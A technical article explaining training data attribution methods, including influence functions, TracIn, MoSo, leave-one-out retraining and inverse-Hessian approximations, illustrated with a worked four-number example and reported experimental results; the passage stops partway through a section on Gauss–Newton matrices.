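# Influence functions, TracIn, Arnoldi iteration and MoSo: estimating which training examples drive a model's predictions

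## What it means for a training example to influence a prediction

Training data attribution traces a model's predictions back to the examples in its training set. Its basic tool is the influence score, which estimates how much a prediction would change if a given training example were left out of training or given more weight. Engineers use these scores to find mislabelled data, explain errors and choose smaller training sets.

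Influence functions, which come from 1970s statistics, use the shape of the loss around the trained model to estimate the effect of removing an example. Arnoldi iteration makes that calculation practical for large networks. TracIn adds up an example's effects during training. MoSo, short for moving-one-sample-out, scores an example by how removing it changes the model's fit to the rest of the training set. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Data Attribution*, note that most studies score single examples, though some score single words, groups of examples or whole datasets.

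### Training, loss and curvature

A model is a function with adjustable numbers called parameters, written together as θ. The training set consists of n examples, z₁ to zₙ. The loss ℓ(z; θ) measures how badly the model does on example z, and training adjusts θ to make the average loss over the training set small.

The usual search method is gradient descent. The gradient is the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. Gradient descent takes a small step in the opposite direction, recomputes the gradient, and repeats. The learning rate η scales each step. For large models, engineers use stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from one example or a small random batch. They also save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, at intervals.

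The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It describes curvature, meaning how quickly the gradient changes as the parameters move. The flatter the loss is around its minimum, the further a small change in the training data can shift that minimum.

For example, suppose we fit a single number θ to the data 1, 2, 3 and 10 with the loss ½(θ − x)². The gradient for a data point x is θ − x, and the Hessian is 1 everywhere. The average gradient is θ − 4, so the optimum is θ = 4, the mean of the data. Starting from θ = 0 with a learning rate of ½, gradient descent on all four numbers moves θ to 2, then 3, then 3.5, approaching 4.

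### Removing an example and training again

The most direct definition of influence is a counterfactual. Train the model on everything, train it again without example zᵢ, and compare the two models on a query z', the example whose prediction is in question. With θ₋ᵢ for the parameters learned without zᵢ, the leave-one-out influence is

I(zᵢ, z') = ℓ(z'; θ₋ᵢ) − ℓ(z'; θ).

*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) uses the same sign convention, in which a positive value means that including the example lowers the loss on the query. Researchers call examples with positive influence proponents or helpful examples, and those with negative influence opponents or harmful ones.

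Let the query be x' = 2. At θ = 4 its loss is ½(4 − 2)² = 2. Removing the 10 lowers the optimum to 2 and the query's loss to 0, so the 10 has an influence of 0 − 2 = −2 and is a harmful example for this query. Removing the 1 raises the optimum to 5 and the query's loss to 4.5, so the 1 has an influence of 4.5 − 2 = +2.5.

Leave-one-out influence resembles leave-one-out cross-validation, which also trains n models, each missing one example. But cross-validation averages the errors on the held-out examples to evaluate the model, as *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out, while influence compares two models to evaluate the example.

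Removal is one end of a continuous scale. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, give the example a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ ℓ(zⱼ; θ) + ε ℓ(zᵢ; θ).

Setting ε = 0 gives ordinary training, and setting ε = −1/n removes the example, because the extra term then cancels the example's share of the average. For the 10 in the running example, the optimum is θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε), which is 4 at ε = 0 and 2 at ε = −¼. The influence function is the slope of θ(ε) at ε = 0, and we can compute it without retraining the model.

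### Where the idea comes from

Statisticians encountered this problem when dealing with outliers. In *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), Frank Hampel studied essentially the first derivative of an estimator, or how fast a statistic such as a mean or a trimmed mean changes when a little weight is put on a particular data value. In 1977, R. Dennis Cook proposed a measure for linear regression, now known as Cook's distance. It sums the squared changes in the model's fitted values at all n data points when one point is deleted, then divides by the number of parameters times the estimated variance of the errors. In the running example, deleting the 10 changes each of the four fitted values by 2. The estimated error variance is 50/3, so the Cook's distance of the 10 is 16 ÷ (50/3) = 0.96. For the 1 it is 0.24.

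Cook's distance measures how far the whole fit moves, without reference to any query. The 10 therefore has by far the largest Cook's distance, even though the 1 has the larger effect on the query x' = 2.

Linear regression also allows the exact effect of deleting an example to be computed without retraining. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses the classical result that the exact shift in the parameters is the first-order estimate divided by 1 − hᵢ. Here hᵢ is the example's leverage, which measures how strongly the fitted value at a point depends on that point's own label. Leverage lies between 0 and 1, is high for points with unusual inputs, and sums over the dataset to the number of parameters. The four numbers share one parameter and have no inputs to distinguish them, so each has leverage ¼. For the 10, the first-order estimate is −1.5, and dividing by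 ¾ gives the true shift of −2. The first-order estimates keep the shifts in the right order when all leverages are equal, but when leverages differ they can rank the wrong example first, and the paper proves that this happens even in plain linear regression.

Cook (1986) doubted that the influence curve was a good basis for deletion diagnostics, because it depends on the true distribution behind the data. Koh and Liang nevertheless applied this first-order approach to neural networks, where no exact deletion formula exists.

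### Three different questions

Leave-one-out retraining measures how a prediction would change if an example were removed from the training set. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Pruthi, Liu and colleagues, 2020), instead measures what the example contributed during the actual training run by following the query's loss from step to step. In the idealised version, each step uses one example, and an example's influence is the total fall in the query's loss over the steps that used it. Summed over all training examples, these influences exactly equal the fall in the query's loss from the start of training to the end, whereas leave-one-out influences need not.

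Someone who wants to shrink a training set has no particular query in mind, so *Data Pruning via Moving-one-Sample-out* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) measures how removing an example changes the loss on the remaining training data. The MoSo score of an example z is the average loss on the other n − 1 examples after retraining without z, minus their average loss under the original model. The average loss on 1, 2 and 3 is 1/3 after retraining without the 10 and 7/3 under the original θ = 4, so the exact score of the 10 is −2.

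The scores of the 1, the 2 and the 3 are negative too. Under this definition, no score can be positive if training reaches the minimum, because the retrained parameters minimise the loss on the remaining data and the original parameters cannot do better on it. Tan and colleagues expect representative examples to score above zero, which can happen only when training stops short of the minimum. It does in their experiments, because they deliberately train the scoring network for a limited number of passes.

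Self-influence is the influence of an example on its own loss. The 10 has a loss of 18 under the full model and 32 under a model trained without it, so its self-influence is 14. Self-influence is high for examples that the model fits well only if it has trained on them, which is why Pruthi and colleagues use it to search for wrong labels. Rare but correct examples also have high self-influence, so a high score is a reason to inspect an example but doesn't prove that its label is wrong.

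The exact answers for the running example are:

| Number removed | Optimum without it | Influence on the query 2 | Self-influence | MoSo score | Cook's distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +2.50 | 3.50 | −0.50 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 4.67 | +1.56 | 1.56 | −0.22 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 4.33 | +0.72 | 0.39 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 2 | −2.00 | 14.00 | −2.00 | 0.96 |

### Duplicated examples

Duplicates show most clearly that the effect of removing an example and the example's contribution are different quantities. Suppose the training set is two copies of the number 2, and the query is again 2. The optimum is 2 with both copies and still 2 with only one, so each copy has a leave-one-out influence of exactly zero.

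The training run starts at θ = 0 and uses one copy per step, with a learning rate of ½. The first copy moves θ to 1 and cuts the query's loss from 2 to ½. The second moves θ to 1.5 and cuts the loss to ⅛. If the two keep alternating, the total reduction from the first copy's steps approaches 1.6 and the total from the second's approaches 0.4, which together make up the full drop in loss from 2 to 0.

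Pruthi and colleagues consider the zeros a flaw in leave-one-out influence, since the copies matter a great deal as a pair. Whether they are a flaw depends on how the scores are used. Zero is the right score for deciding whether to drop one redundant copy, but deleting every example that scores zero would remove both copies, and θ would never leave its starting point. The run-based scores are odd in a different way, because they give two identical examples 1.6 and 0.4 purely by their order of appearance.

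The difficulty also arises when copies only partly cancel each other. Adding a second 10 to the running example raises the mean to 5.2. Removing one 10 then lowers the mean by 1.2, while removing both lowers it by 3.2, or 2.67 times as much. Hu and colleagues derive the general ratio for c copies in linear regression, c(1 − h)/(1 − ch), which always exceeds c and grows without limit as h approaches 1/c. So a cluster of examples with modest individual scores can have a very large joint effect.

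When a query is a copy of a training example, that example may not be the most influential one. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (2021) makes this point while arguing that leave-one-out is not a gold standard. Its reasoning is that a model with limited memory relies on patterns that many examples share, so removing the copy may barely move the decision boundary. In the table, the query is 2 and the training set includes a 2, but the 1 has more influence because it is further from the mean and pulls θ down more.

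### Why exact retraining is out of reach

Measuring leave-one-out influence for a whole training set takes n + 1 training runs, one on the full data and one for each missing example. In the example with four numbers, this means computing five averages. For ImageNet-1K, a standard collection of about 1.28 million labelled training images, Tan and colleagues estimate that computing their score exactly would take more than 45 years on one V100 graphics processor. This estimate looks far too low, because 45 years spread over 1.28 million runs leaves under 19 minutes for each, far too little to train a normal image classifier on such hardware.

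Randomness in training increases the number of runs needed to measure influence. Neural networks start from random parameters and see their data in random order, so two runs on identical data give different predictions, and these differences can obscure the effect of removing one example. Hammoudeh and Lowd note that estimating a single example's influence to within a standard deviation of σ takes a number of runs proportional to 1/σ², and estimating the influence of all n training examples takes n times as many.

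*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) shows how small the effect of one training example can be. Its experiment removed single examples from a dataset on concrete strength and retrained a small neural network. For individual retrained models, the correlation between predicted and measured outputs was close to 0. Averages over a very large number of runs revealed real but tiny differences between the removed examples, which the attribution method had detected. *MAGIC* (2025) poses the attribution problem for one particular trained model instead of for the average over possible runs.

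### Checking scores without removing examples one by one

If removing single examples takes too much compute and gives results too noisy to serve as a test, the natural substitute is to make larger changes to the training set. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) built the linear datamodeling score (LDS) on this idea in *TRAK*. The score uses Spearman's rank correlation, which replaces the values in two lists by their ranks and computes the ordinary correlation of the ranks. This correlation is 1 when both lists have the same order, −1 when the orders are opposite, and near 0 when they are unrelated.

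To compute the LDS for a query, an evaluator

1. draws m random subsets of the training set, each containing a fixed fraction α of the examples;
2. trains a model on each subset and records its output on the query;
3. predicts each output by adding up the influence scores of the examples in the subset;
4. takes the rank correlation between predictions and real outputs.

The average over many queries is the method's LDS. When positive scores mean a lower loss, the output in step 2 must be the negative loss, so that higher is better in both lists.

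In the running example, α = ½ gives six possible pairs, which we score by summing the exact leave-one-out influences. The sums rank the pair 1 and 2 first with 4.06, then 1 and 3 with 3.22, then 2 and 3 with 2.28. The best pair is actually 1 and 3, since its mean is exactly 2, and the other two tie for second. The three pairs that include the 10 come last in both rankings, in the same order. The rank correlation is 0.90. Perfect leave-one-out scores therefore fall short of a perfect LDS even without randomness, because adding scores ignores how examples act together. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) raises this limitation and also notes that rank correlation measures only the order of the predicted outcomes, not their size. A method can reach an LDS of 1 while every predicted change is wrong by a factor of a hundred.

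The LDS takes less compute than leave-one-out retraining, but it still requires training many models. Park and colleagues find 100 to 500 sufficient, and evaluators often train several per subset to average out the randomness between runs. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) measured this randomness in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. For a small image classifier trained on the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the variance between runs on the same subset was 3.43 times the variance due to the choice of subset, for the median query. For the language models BERT and GPT-2 on standard text datasets, the ratios were 0.19 and 0.39.

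Noise of this kind pulls the measured correlation towards zero. By their formula, the ordinary correlation shrinks by a factor of √(1 + λ/R), where λ is the noise ratio and R is the number of runs per subset. With five runs per subset on the image task, a flawless method would score about 0.77. Vary and colleagues correct for this by estimating the noise from as few as two runs per subset. Without such a correction, LDS values from different tasks are hard to compare.

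## The influence function and what it estimates in a neural network

The formula for the influence function follows from the fact that the model trained on the full data is at a minimum of the training loss, where the gradient is zero.

### Deriving the formula

Let R(θ) be the average training loss and H its Hessian at the trained parameters θ. Koh and Liang give the standard derivation:

1. Since θ minimises R, ∇R(θ) = 0.
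2. Giving example z extra weight ε moves the minimum to θ(ε), where the gradient of the new objective is zero: ∇R(θ(ε)) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ(ε)) = 0.
3. Write Δ for the shift θ(ε) − θ. When Δ is small, a gradient at θ(ε) is roughly the gradient at θ plus the curvature times Δ. The condition becomes ∇R(θ) + ε∇ℓ(z; θ) + [H + ε∇²ℓ(z; θ)]Δ ≈ 0.
4. The first term is zero by step 1. The term ε∇²ℓ(z; θ)Δ multiplies two small quantities, so we drop it. This leaves HΔ ≈ −ε∇ℓ(z; θ), or Δ ≈ −εH⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).
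5. Removing z means setting ε = −1/n, which gives a parameter change of about (1/n)H⁻¹∇ℓ(z; θ).
6. A small parameter change alters the query's loss by about the gradient of that loss times the change. The estimated influence is therefore

I(z, z') ≈ (1/n) ∇ℓ(z'; θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

The superscript ᵀ indicates a dot product of the two vectors, which gives a single number. Koh and Liang's own score is the slope for up-weighting, so it has the opposite sign and no factor of 1/n.

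An example gets a large score when its own gradient is large and lines up with the query's. A large gradient usually means the model fits the example badly. The matrix H⁻¹ gives extra weight to directions in which the training loss is flat, because moving the parameters in those directions barely raises the loss on the other examples. Koh and Liang showed that this matters in a model that separates handwritten 1s from 7s. Pixel values are never negative, so every training 7 would count as helpful for a test 7 without H⁻¹, but many turn out to be harmful when it is included.

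The derivation makes three main assumptions. The first is that the loss is strictly convex, so it has a single minimum. The loss must also have second derivatives and curve upwards in every direction at the minimum, so that H exists and has an inverse. The second assumption is that training has reached the minimum, since step 1 fails otherwise. The third is that the change in weight is small, since steps 3, 4 and 6 otherwise lose accuracy.

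### Two approximations in the four-number example

The running example, with the data 1, 2, 3 and 10, meets every assumption except that the change in weight is small, since removing one of four examples takes away a quarter of the data. At θ = 4, the gradient for the 10 is −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing the 10 changes the parameter by −6/4 = −1.5. The actual change is −2. The query's gradient is 2, so the predicted change in its loss is 2 × (−1.5) = −3, while the actual change is again −2.

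| Number removed | Gradient at θ = 4 | Estimated shift in θ | Exact shift | Estimated influence on the query 2 | Exact influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.75 | +1.00 | +1.50 | +2.50 |
| 2 | 2 | +0.50 | +0.67 | +1.00 | +1.56 |
| 3 | 1 | +0.25 | +0.33 | +0.50 | +0.72 |
| 10 | −6 | −1.50 | −2.00 | −3.00 | −2.00 |

The formula puts the four numbers in the right order but gets every size wrong, because it replaces two curves with straight lines. The first curve is the path of the parameter, θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε)/(1 + ε). Its slope at ε = 0 is 6, which gives a shift of −1.5 at ε = −¼, but the actual shift is −2. The second curve is the query's loss, which is a parabola in θ. Its slope at θ = 4 is 2, so the straight line gives a drop in loss of 3 for a shift of −1.5. The actual drop for that shift is 1.875, because the parabola flattens as θ approaches the query.

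For the 10 and this query, the two errors have opposite signs. Correcting only the parameter shift would give 2 × (−2) = −4, which is further from the true value than the uncorrected −3. For the self-influence of the 10, the errors have the same sign. The formula gives 9, correcting the shift raises this to 12, and also using the real loss curve gives the exact value of 14. A better estimate of the parameters therefore guarantees a better estimate of the loss only if we evaluate the loss at the new parameters.

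### Correcting for leverage

The error in the parameter shift comes from the term dropped in step 4. Removing an example also removes its share of the curvature, and the formula ignores this. If we keep the term and set ε = −1/n, the shift becomes

Δ ≈ (1/n) [H − (1/n)∇²ℓ(z; θ)]⁻¹ ∇ℓ(z; θ).

In the example, the bracket is 1 − ¼ = ¾, which is one minus the leverage. This classical correction gives the exact shift of −2. The expression is also a single Newton step on the remaining data, which jumps to the minimum of the parabola that matches the loss's slope and curvature at the starting point. The step is exact here because the loss is a parabola.

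Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, apply this correction to each example and add the results when several examples are removed together. A separate Newton step for each set would be more accurate but would require a new matrix inversion each time. In logistic regression, which predicts the probability p of one of two classes from inputs x, the rescaling requires no further inversion. The leverage is h = p(1 − p) xᵀH⁻¹x / n, and the estimated shift is the ordinary estimate divided by 1 − h.

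They tested the method on five two-class tasks with images, emails and sound recordings, fitting logistic regression to fixed features. They removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training data, either at random or in clusters, and refitted the model. The ordinary formula typically underestimated the effects, while the rescaled estimates were close to the actual effects and to the estimates from the full Newton step. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) had already found the same underestimation for groups.

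The size of the correction depends on the number of parameters per example. Without regularisation, the average leverage is the number of parameters divided by n. For 40,000 film reviews with 512 features each, this is about 0.013, and rescaling changes a typical estimate by about 1%. A task of classifying images as dogs or fish has 2,048 features and only 1,800 images, so the correction can be large. Consistent with this, Rubinstein and Hopkins found that the two methods agreed when reviews were plentiful and diverged as the number of reviews fell. On the dog and fish images, the methods agreed only under strong regularisation, which penalises large parameters and adds curvature.

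The difference can matter when data is mislabelled. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a wrongly labelled test image to a training set of cars and trucks, then estimated how removing it would change the model's output for that image. The ordinary formula again underestimated the effect, so a search for poisoned data that relied on it could miss such an image.

The theorem bounds the gap between the rescaled estimate and the full Newton step. The bound grows with the square of the number of examples removed. It is tight only when different examples affect different parameters, which near-duplicates do not. All the experiments used convex models. Deep networks are not convex, and they also violate the derivation's other assumptions.

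### The first tests on a neural network

Koh and Liang brought the formula into deep learning in 2017, starting with a case where the assumptions hold. They trained a regularised logistic regression with 7,840 parameters on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. For one misclassified test image, they took the 500 training images with the largest estimated influence and retrained the model without each one in turn. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual changes.

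They then trained a convolutional network with 2,616 parameters on a tenth of MNIST. After 500,000 steps it had not converged, and its Hessian was not positive definite, meaning that the loss did not curve upwards in every direction. To make the matrix safely invertible, they added a damping term λ = 0.01 to its diagonal. For the 100 most influential training images, they measured the actual changes by removing each image and continuing from the trained parameters for 30,000 steps, rather than training again from random parameters. The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86.

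The formula also considerably overestimated influence for the hinge loss used in support vector machines. This loss consists of two straight pieces that meet at a sharp corner, so its second derivative doesn't indicate how close an example is to the corner. When Koh and Liang computed the scores with a slightly rounded version of the loss, the correlation with the real effects rose to 0.95.

They also used the scores to diagnose models. They took hospital data on 20,000 diabetic patients and removed all but four of the children from the training set, three of whom had returned to hospital. The model then misclassified many children in the test set. For one such child, the four training children each had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next most influential patient, whereas the model's coefficient for being a child did not stand out. They also flipped 10% of the labels in a set of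 4,147 emails. Checking emails in order of self-influence found the wrong labels faster than checking those with the highest loss first.

### Basu and colleagues on fragility

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested whether the good result from the tiny 2,616-parameter network carried over to other networks. Their first network, trained on the Iris dataset of flower measurements, was small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. Like Koh and Liang, they measured the real effects by continuing training from the trained parameters. With weight decay, a form of regularisation that shrinks parameters towards zero, the rank correlation between estimated and real effects was 0.97. Without it, the Hessian was singular (it had no inverse), and the correlation fell to 0.508 even with damping. Widening the network from 8 to 50 units lowered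 the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it.

On larger tasks, they took one test image at a time and compared estimates with real effects for its 40 most influential training images. For the MNIST image with the highest loss, the rank correlation was 0.87 with the small convolutional network, 0.51 with LeNet, which has 44,000 parameters, and 0.22 with the 50-layer ResNet-50. The correlation also depended on the test image. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 photographs, it was 0.36 for the test image with the highest loss but only 0.09 for one with a median loss.

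The role of weight decay is less clear than the Iris result suggests. On CIFAR-10, training without it raised the rank correlation for the highest-loss image from 0.63 to 0.73 with VGG13 and from 0.42 to 0.69 with ResNet-18. Each correlation comes from one query and 40 training images, so these differences may partly be noise.

The study's largest test used ResNet-50 on ImageNet, with two test images and 50 training images for each. All correlations were below 0.15. But Basu and colleagues found that training for two more passes over the full training set changed the loss on one of the test images by 0.679. Further training could easily have obscured the effect of removing one of the 1.2 million training images, so the low correlations do not show whether the estimates or the measurements were inaccurate.

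### A different target

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, argued that most of the mismatch does not come from errors in computing the formula. They split the gap between the estimate and full retraining into five parts:

1. The warm-start gap is the difference between training again from the original starting parameters, a cold start, and continuing from the trained ones, a warm start. With a strictly convex loss both end at the same minimum. A network with more parameters than examples has many minima, and the starting point affects which one it reaches.
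2. The proximity gap comes from damping, which has the same effect as penalising any move away from the trained parameters. In the running example, damping of ½ would cut the true shift from −2 to −1.2.
3. The non-convergence gap arises when training stops before the minimum. Retraining then both removes an example and finishes the unfinished training.
4. The linearisation error comes from replacing curves by straight lines.
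5. The solver error comes from approximating H⁻¹, which is too large to compute exactly for most networks.

The running example shows why the third gap matters. Suppose training stops at θ = 3.5. If we then remove the 10 and train to the end, θ falls to 2, a change of −1.5. Training to the end on all four numbers would have raised θ to 4. The change of −1.5 therefore combines +0.5 from finishing the training with −2 from removing the 10.

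Bae and colleagues therefore defined a target that leaves out the unfinished training. They call it the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. Let θˢ be the parameters at which training stopped and f(x; θ) the network's output for input x. The PBRF for removing z is the θ that minimises

(1/n) Σⱼ D(f(xⱼ; θ), f(xⱼ; θˢ)) − (1/n) ℓ(z; θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖².

The first term keeps the outputs on the training data close to what they were. D is a Bregman divergence, which for squared error is half the squared difference between the new and old outputs. The second term raises the loss on the example to be removed, and the third is the penalty that corresponds to damping. At θˢ = 3.5 with no damping, the PBRF shift for the 10 is −2.17, and the influence formula's linear approximation of that shift is −1.63.

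The experiments covered logistic regression, small fully connected networks, an autoencoder, several convolutional networks and a two-layer language model. In logistic regression all five parts were small. In the neural networks the first three dominated, and in most of them the last two were at least ten times smaller. On MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared the influence estimates with the change in test loss under a cold start, a warm start and the PBRF. Each cell gives the ordinary correlation and then the rank correlation:

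| Compared with | Fully connected | LeNet | AlexNet | VGG13 | ResNet-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold start | −0.55 / 0.01 | −0.19 / 0.12 | −0.16 / −0.08 | 0.45 / −0.07 | 0.09 / −0.06 |
| Warm start | 0.22 / 0.35 | 0.32 / 0.25 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.02 / 0.09 |
| PBRF | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.98 / 0.77 | 0.81 / 0.76 |

Bae and colleagues removed only 20 training examples per network. In a sample that small, unrelated quantities have a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty, so most of the table's correlations for cold and warm starts are indistinguishable from zero, while those for the PBRF clearly are not. Bae and colleagues also chose their examples at random, whereas Koh and Liang, like Basu and colleagues, tested the examples with the largest estimated influence, whose effects are easier to distinguish from noise. This difference in selection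 probably explains part of the gap between the correlation of 0.86 reported in 2017 and the warm-start figures in the table.

The study also varied one factor at a time. Weight decay reduced all five parts, consistent with the Iris result. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so the estimate was closer to the PBRF, but the PBRF was further from retraining. Wider networks had a smaller linearisation error, although Basu and colleagues had found worse correlations as width grew. The two findings are compatible if the other gaps outweigh this improvement. Depth had no strong effect, which contradicts the earlier study.

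The influence formula agrees closely with the PBRF partly because Bae and colleagues built the PBRF so that the formula would be its first-order approximation. The table shows that the approximation is also good in practice. Whether the PBRF is the right target depends on the use. It suits someone looking for mislabelled examples, because it measures which ones make the current model worse. Someone who plans to delete data and train a new model from scratch needs the cold-start result, which the formula did not predict in these tests.

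*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) treats influence scores as approximations of the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) and applies them to language models with up to 52 billion parameters. It replaces the Hessian with the damped Gauss–Newton matrix, which leaves out the curvature of the network's outputs with respect to its parameters. If the loss is convex in the outputs, the undamped matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so any positive damping makes it invertible.

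### How predictions fade with further training

A warm start is closer to what the formula estimates, but the length of the further training also matters. In *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) proved that the formula holds without strict convexity. If the Hessian at a stationary point is invertible, slightly changing an example's weight leaves a stationary point nearby, and the formula gives the direction to it. But the proof does not guarantee that retraining will end at that point.

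Damping may also be far too weak to make the Hessian positive definite. In one ResNet, the most negative eigenvalue was about −5, while the usual regularisation was around 0.0001. The damping would have to exceed about 5 to make every eigenvalue positive, which would greatly change the estimate.

The more serious difficulty is that two training runs diverge even when their losses differ only slightly. Schioppa and colleagues proved an upper bound on the distance between a run on the original loss and a run on a slightly reweighted one. The bound is proportional to the change in weight but grows exponentially with the sum of the learning rates over all steps. Such bounds often greatly overestimate the distance, so they also measured it. They continued training BERT on a sentiment task and a ResNet on CIFAR-10, with and without up-weighting 16 examples. Although the order of the data and all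 random choices were the same in both runs, the distance grew exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

In the four-number example, by contrast, if we remove the 10 and continue from θ = 4 with a learning rate of ½, θ moves to 3, then 2.5, then 2.25, and eventually settles at 2. Nearby training runs converge under a convex loss of this kind but can diverge in a deep network.

Schioppa and colleagues then tested how the drift affects predictions. They down-weighted each of 32 training examples in turn, continued training, and recorded the loss on 16 test examples after every step. For BERT, the correlation between influence scores and actual changes in loss was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. For the ResNet, it was never as high and declined steadily. They concluded that the scores predict the effect of brief fine-tuning and should not be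 tested against complete retraining.

This suggests a different way to repair errors. For each wrong prediction, the method relabels the 50 training examples that most supported it with the query's correct answer, then fine-tunes the model for at most 50 steps. On the sentiment task, this worked far better than relabelling random examples from the same class. On CIFAR-10, it raised the success rate by only 2%, which fits the weaker correlations for the ResNet.

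### Influence as a shift in the distribution of outcomes

If small changes to a training run can produce a very different model, a single run is a poor standard of comparison. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* therefore treats a trained model as a random draw from a distribution over possible models, which depends on the training data. An example's distributional influence is the difference between an output's distribution with the example in the training set and its distribution without it.

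The difference can be measured as a change in mean, a change in variance, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The choice of measure can change which example is most influential. In a small regression task, removing one data point shifted the average prediction the most. Removing its neighbour shifted it only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run.

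The paper also justifies the influence formula without relying on convexity. It starts from unrolled differentiation, which follows the effect of a tiny change in an example's weight through every step of training. The result converges to the influence function, apart from a possible component along directions in which the loss is completely flat, provided that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace and the run settles quickly enough in a local minimum. In the running example, suppose training starts at θ = 0 and uses all four numbers at every step, with a learning rate of ½. The estimated effect of removing the 10 is −1.25 after one step and −1.69 after three, then approaches −1.5, the value from the influence formula. For a small network trained on data about concrete strength, the two methods' predictions reached a correlation of about 90% late in training.

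This theorem is consistent with the results on drift because it concerns the effect of an infinitesimal change in weight, whereas Schioppa and colleagues made finite changes and watched individual runs diverge. A prediction can be right about the average even if it is wrong for nearly every run, as in the earlier leave-one-out experiment on concrete strength.

Even with a fixed random seed, retraining without one example can end up far from the original run, because when batches have a fixed size, the deletion changes which batches later examples appear in. The paper compared the two views on CIFAR-10 with a Swin transformer, a type of image classifier. One method removed the 5,000 images that seemed most harmful to a single model, then retrained with that model's seed. The other averaged the estimates over ten models with different seeds before choosing which images to remove. Both improved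 test accuracy over training on all the data, and averaging improved it more. This favours the distributional view, although averaging ten scores would also help by cancelling errors in the individual estimates.

### Whether high scores find the relevant text

Averaging over many retrained models isn't feasible for large language models, so researchers need other ways to check attribution methods. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested whether the training sentences with the highest scores contain what the model needed to learn. They chose a property, such as a type of grammatical construction or a particular fact, and split the training text into sentences with and without it. They then trained one model on all the sentences and another only on those without the property. If only the first model handled test sentences that depend on the property, it must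 have learned the property from the sentences withheld from the second, so a good attribution method should rank those sentences highly.

The models resembled GPT-2, and their training sets ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens (word pieces). On average, high-scoring sentences were relevant to the query, but they did not always contain the property itself. The share that did varied with the property, the size of the model and the method of approximating the Hessian.

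Sindlinger and colleagues also scaled the gradients to equal length so that a few very large ones would not dominate the ranking. The resulting scores measure how well two gradients line up after the curvature correction, and no longer estimate how much the loss would change if a sentence were removed. The experiment therefore tests retrieval, and good results would not show that the formula predicts the outcome of retraining.

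## Approximating the inverse Hessian

The influence formula contains H⁻¹, the inverse of the Hessian, which has a row and a column for each of the model's p parameters. ResNet-18, a fairly small image classifier, has 11 million parameters, so its Hessian would fill nearly 500 terabytes at four bytes per entry. The Hessian of a language model with 7 billion parameters would fill about 200 million terabytes. Inverting the matrix would take a number of operations proportional to p³.

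But the formula only uses the product of H⁻¹ with a vector. Because H is symmetric, we can solve for s = H⁻¹∇ℓ(z'; θ) once per query, then take the dot product of s with every training gradient and divide by n. We then do the slow step, multiplying by H⁻¹, once per query instead of once per training example.

### Hessian-vector products

Multiplying H by a vector v gives the rate at which the gradient changes as the parameters move in the direction v. For a small number δ,

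Hv ≈ [∇R(θ + δv) − ∇R(θ − δv)] / 2δ.

Approximating a Hessian-vector product by finite differences takes two gradient calculations and never forms the matrix, so it stores only a few vectors of length p. Automatic differentiation gives the exact product with a similar amount of computation. To save time, most methods compute the product on a random batch instead of the whole training set.

### The Gauss–Newton substitute

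Multiplying an eigenvector of the Hessian H by H only stretches or flips it, and its eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss in that direction. In a neural network, some eigenvalues are usually negative, so the loss curves downwards in those directions and the influence formula points towards a maximum along them. A little damping can make this worse. For example, adding 1.01 to an eigenvalue of −1 leaves 0.01, and the inverse then multiplies the gradient's component in that direction by 100.

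The usual remedy is the Gauss–Newton matrix from the previous section, which has no negative eigenvalues for the usual losses:

G = (1/n) Σᵢ JᵢᵀBᵢJᵢ.

Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs on example i with respect to the parameters, and Bᵢ contains the second derivatives of the loss with respect to those outputs. G omits the second part of the Hessian, which multiplies the curvature of each output by the slope of the loss with respect to that output.

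For example, suppose a network with parameters a and b outputs ab, and its loss is ½(ab − 4)², where 4 is the target. At a = b = 1, the Hessian has 1s on its diagonal and −2s elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are 3 and −1. Every entry of G is 1, so its eigenvalues are 2 and 0. The two matrices differ only in their off-diagonal entries, by the prediction error ab − 4 = −3. The difference disappears when the network fits the target exactly.

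*Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (Klochkov and Liu, 2024) computes a product with G using three forward passes and one backward pass.

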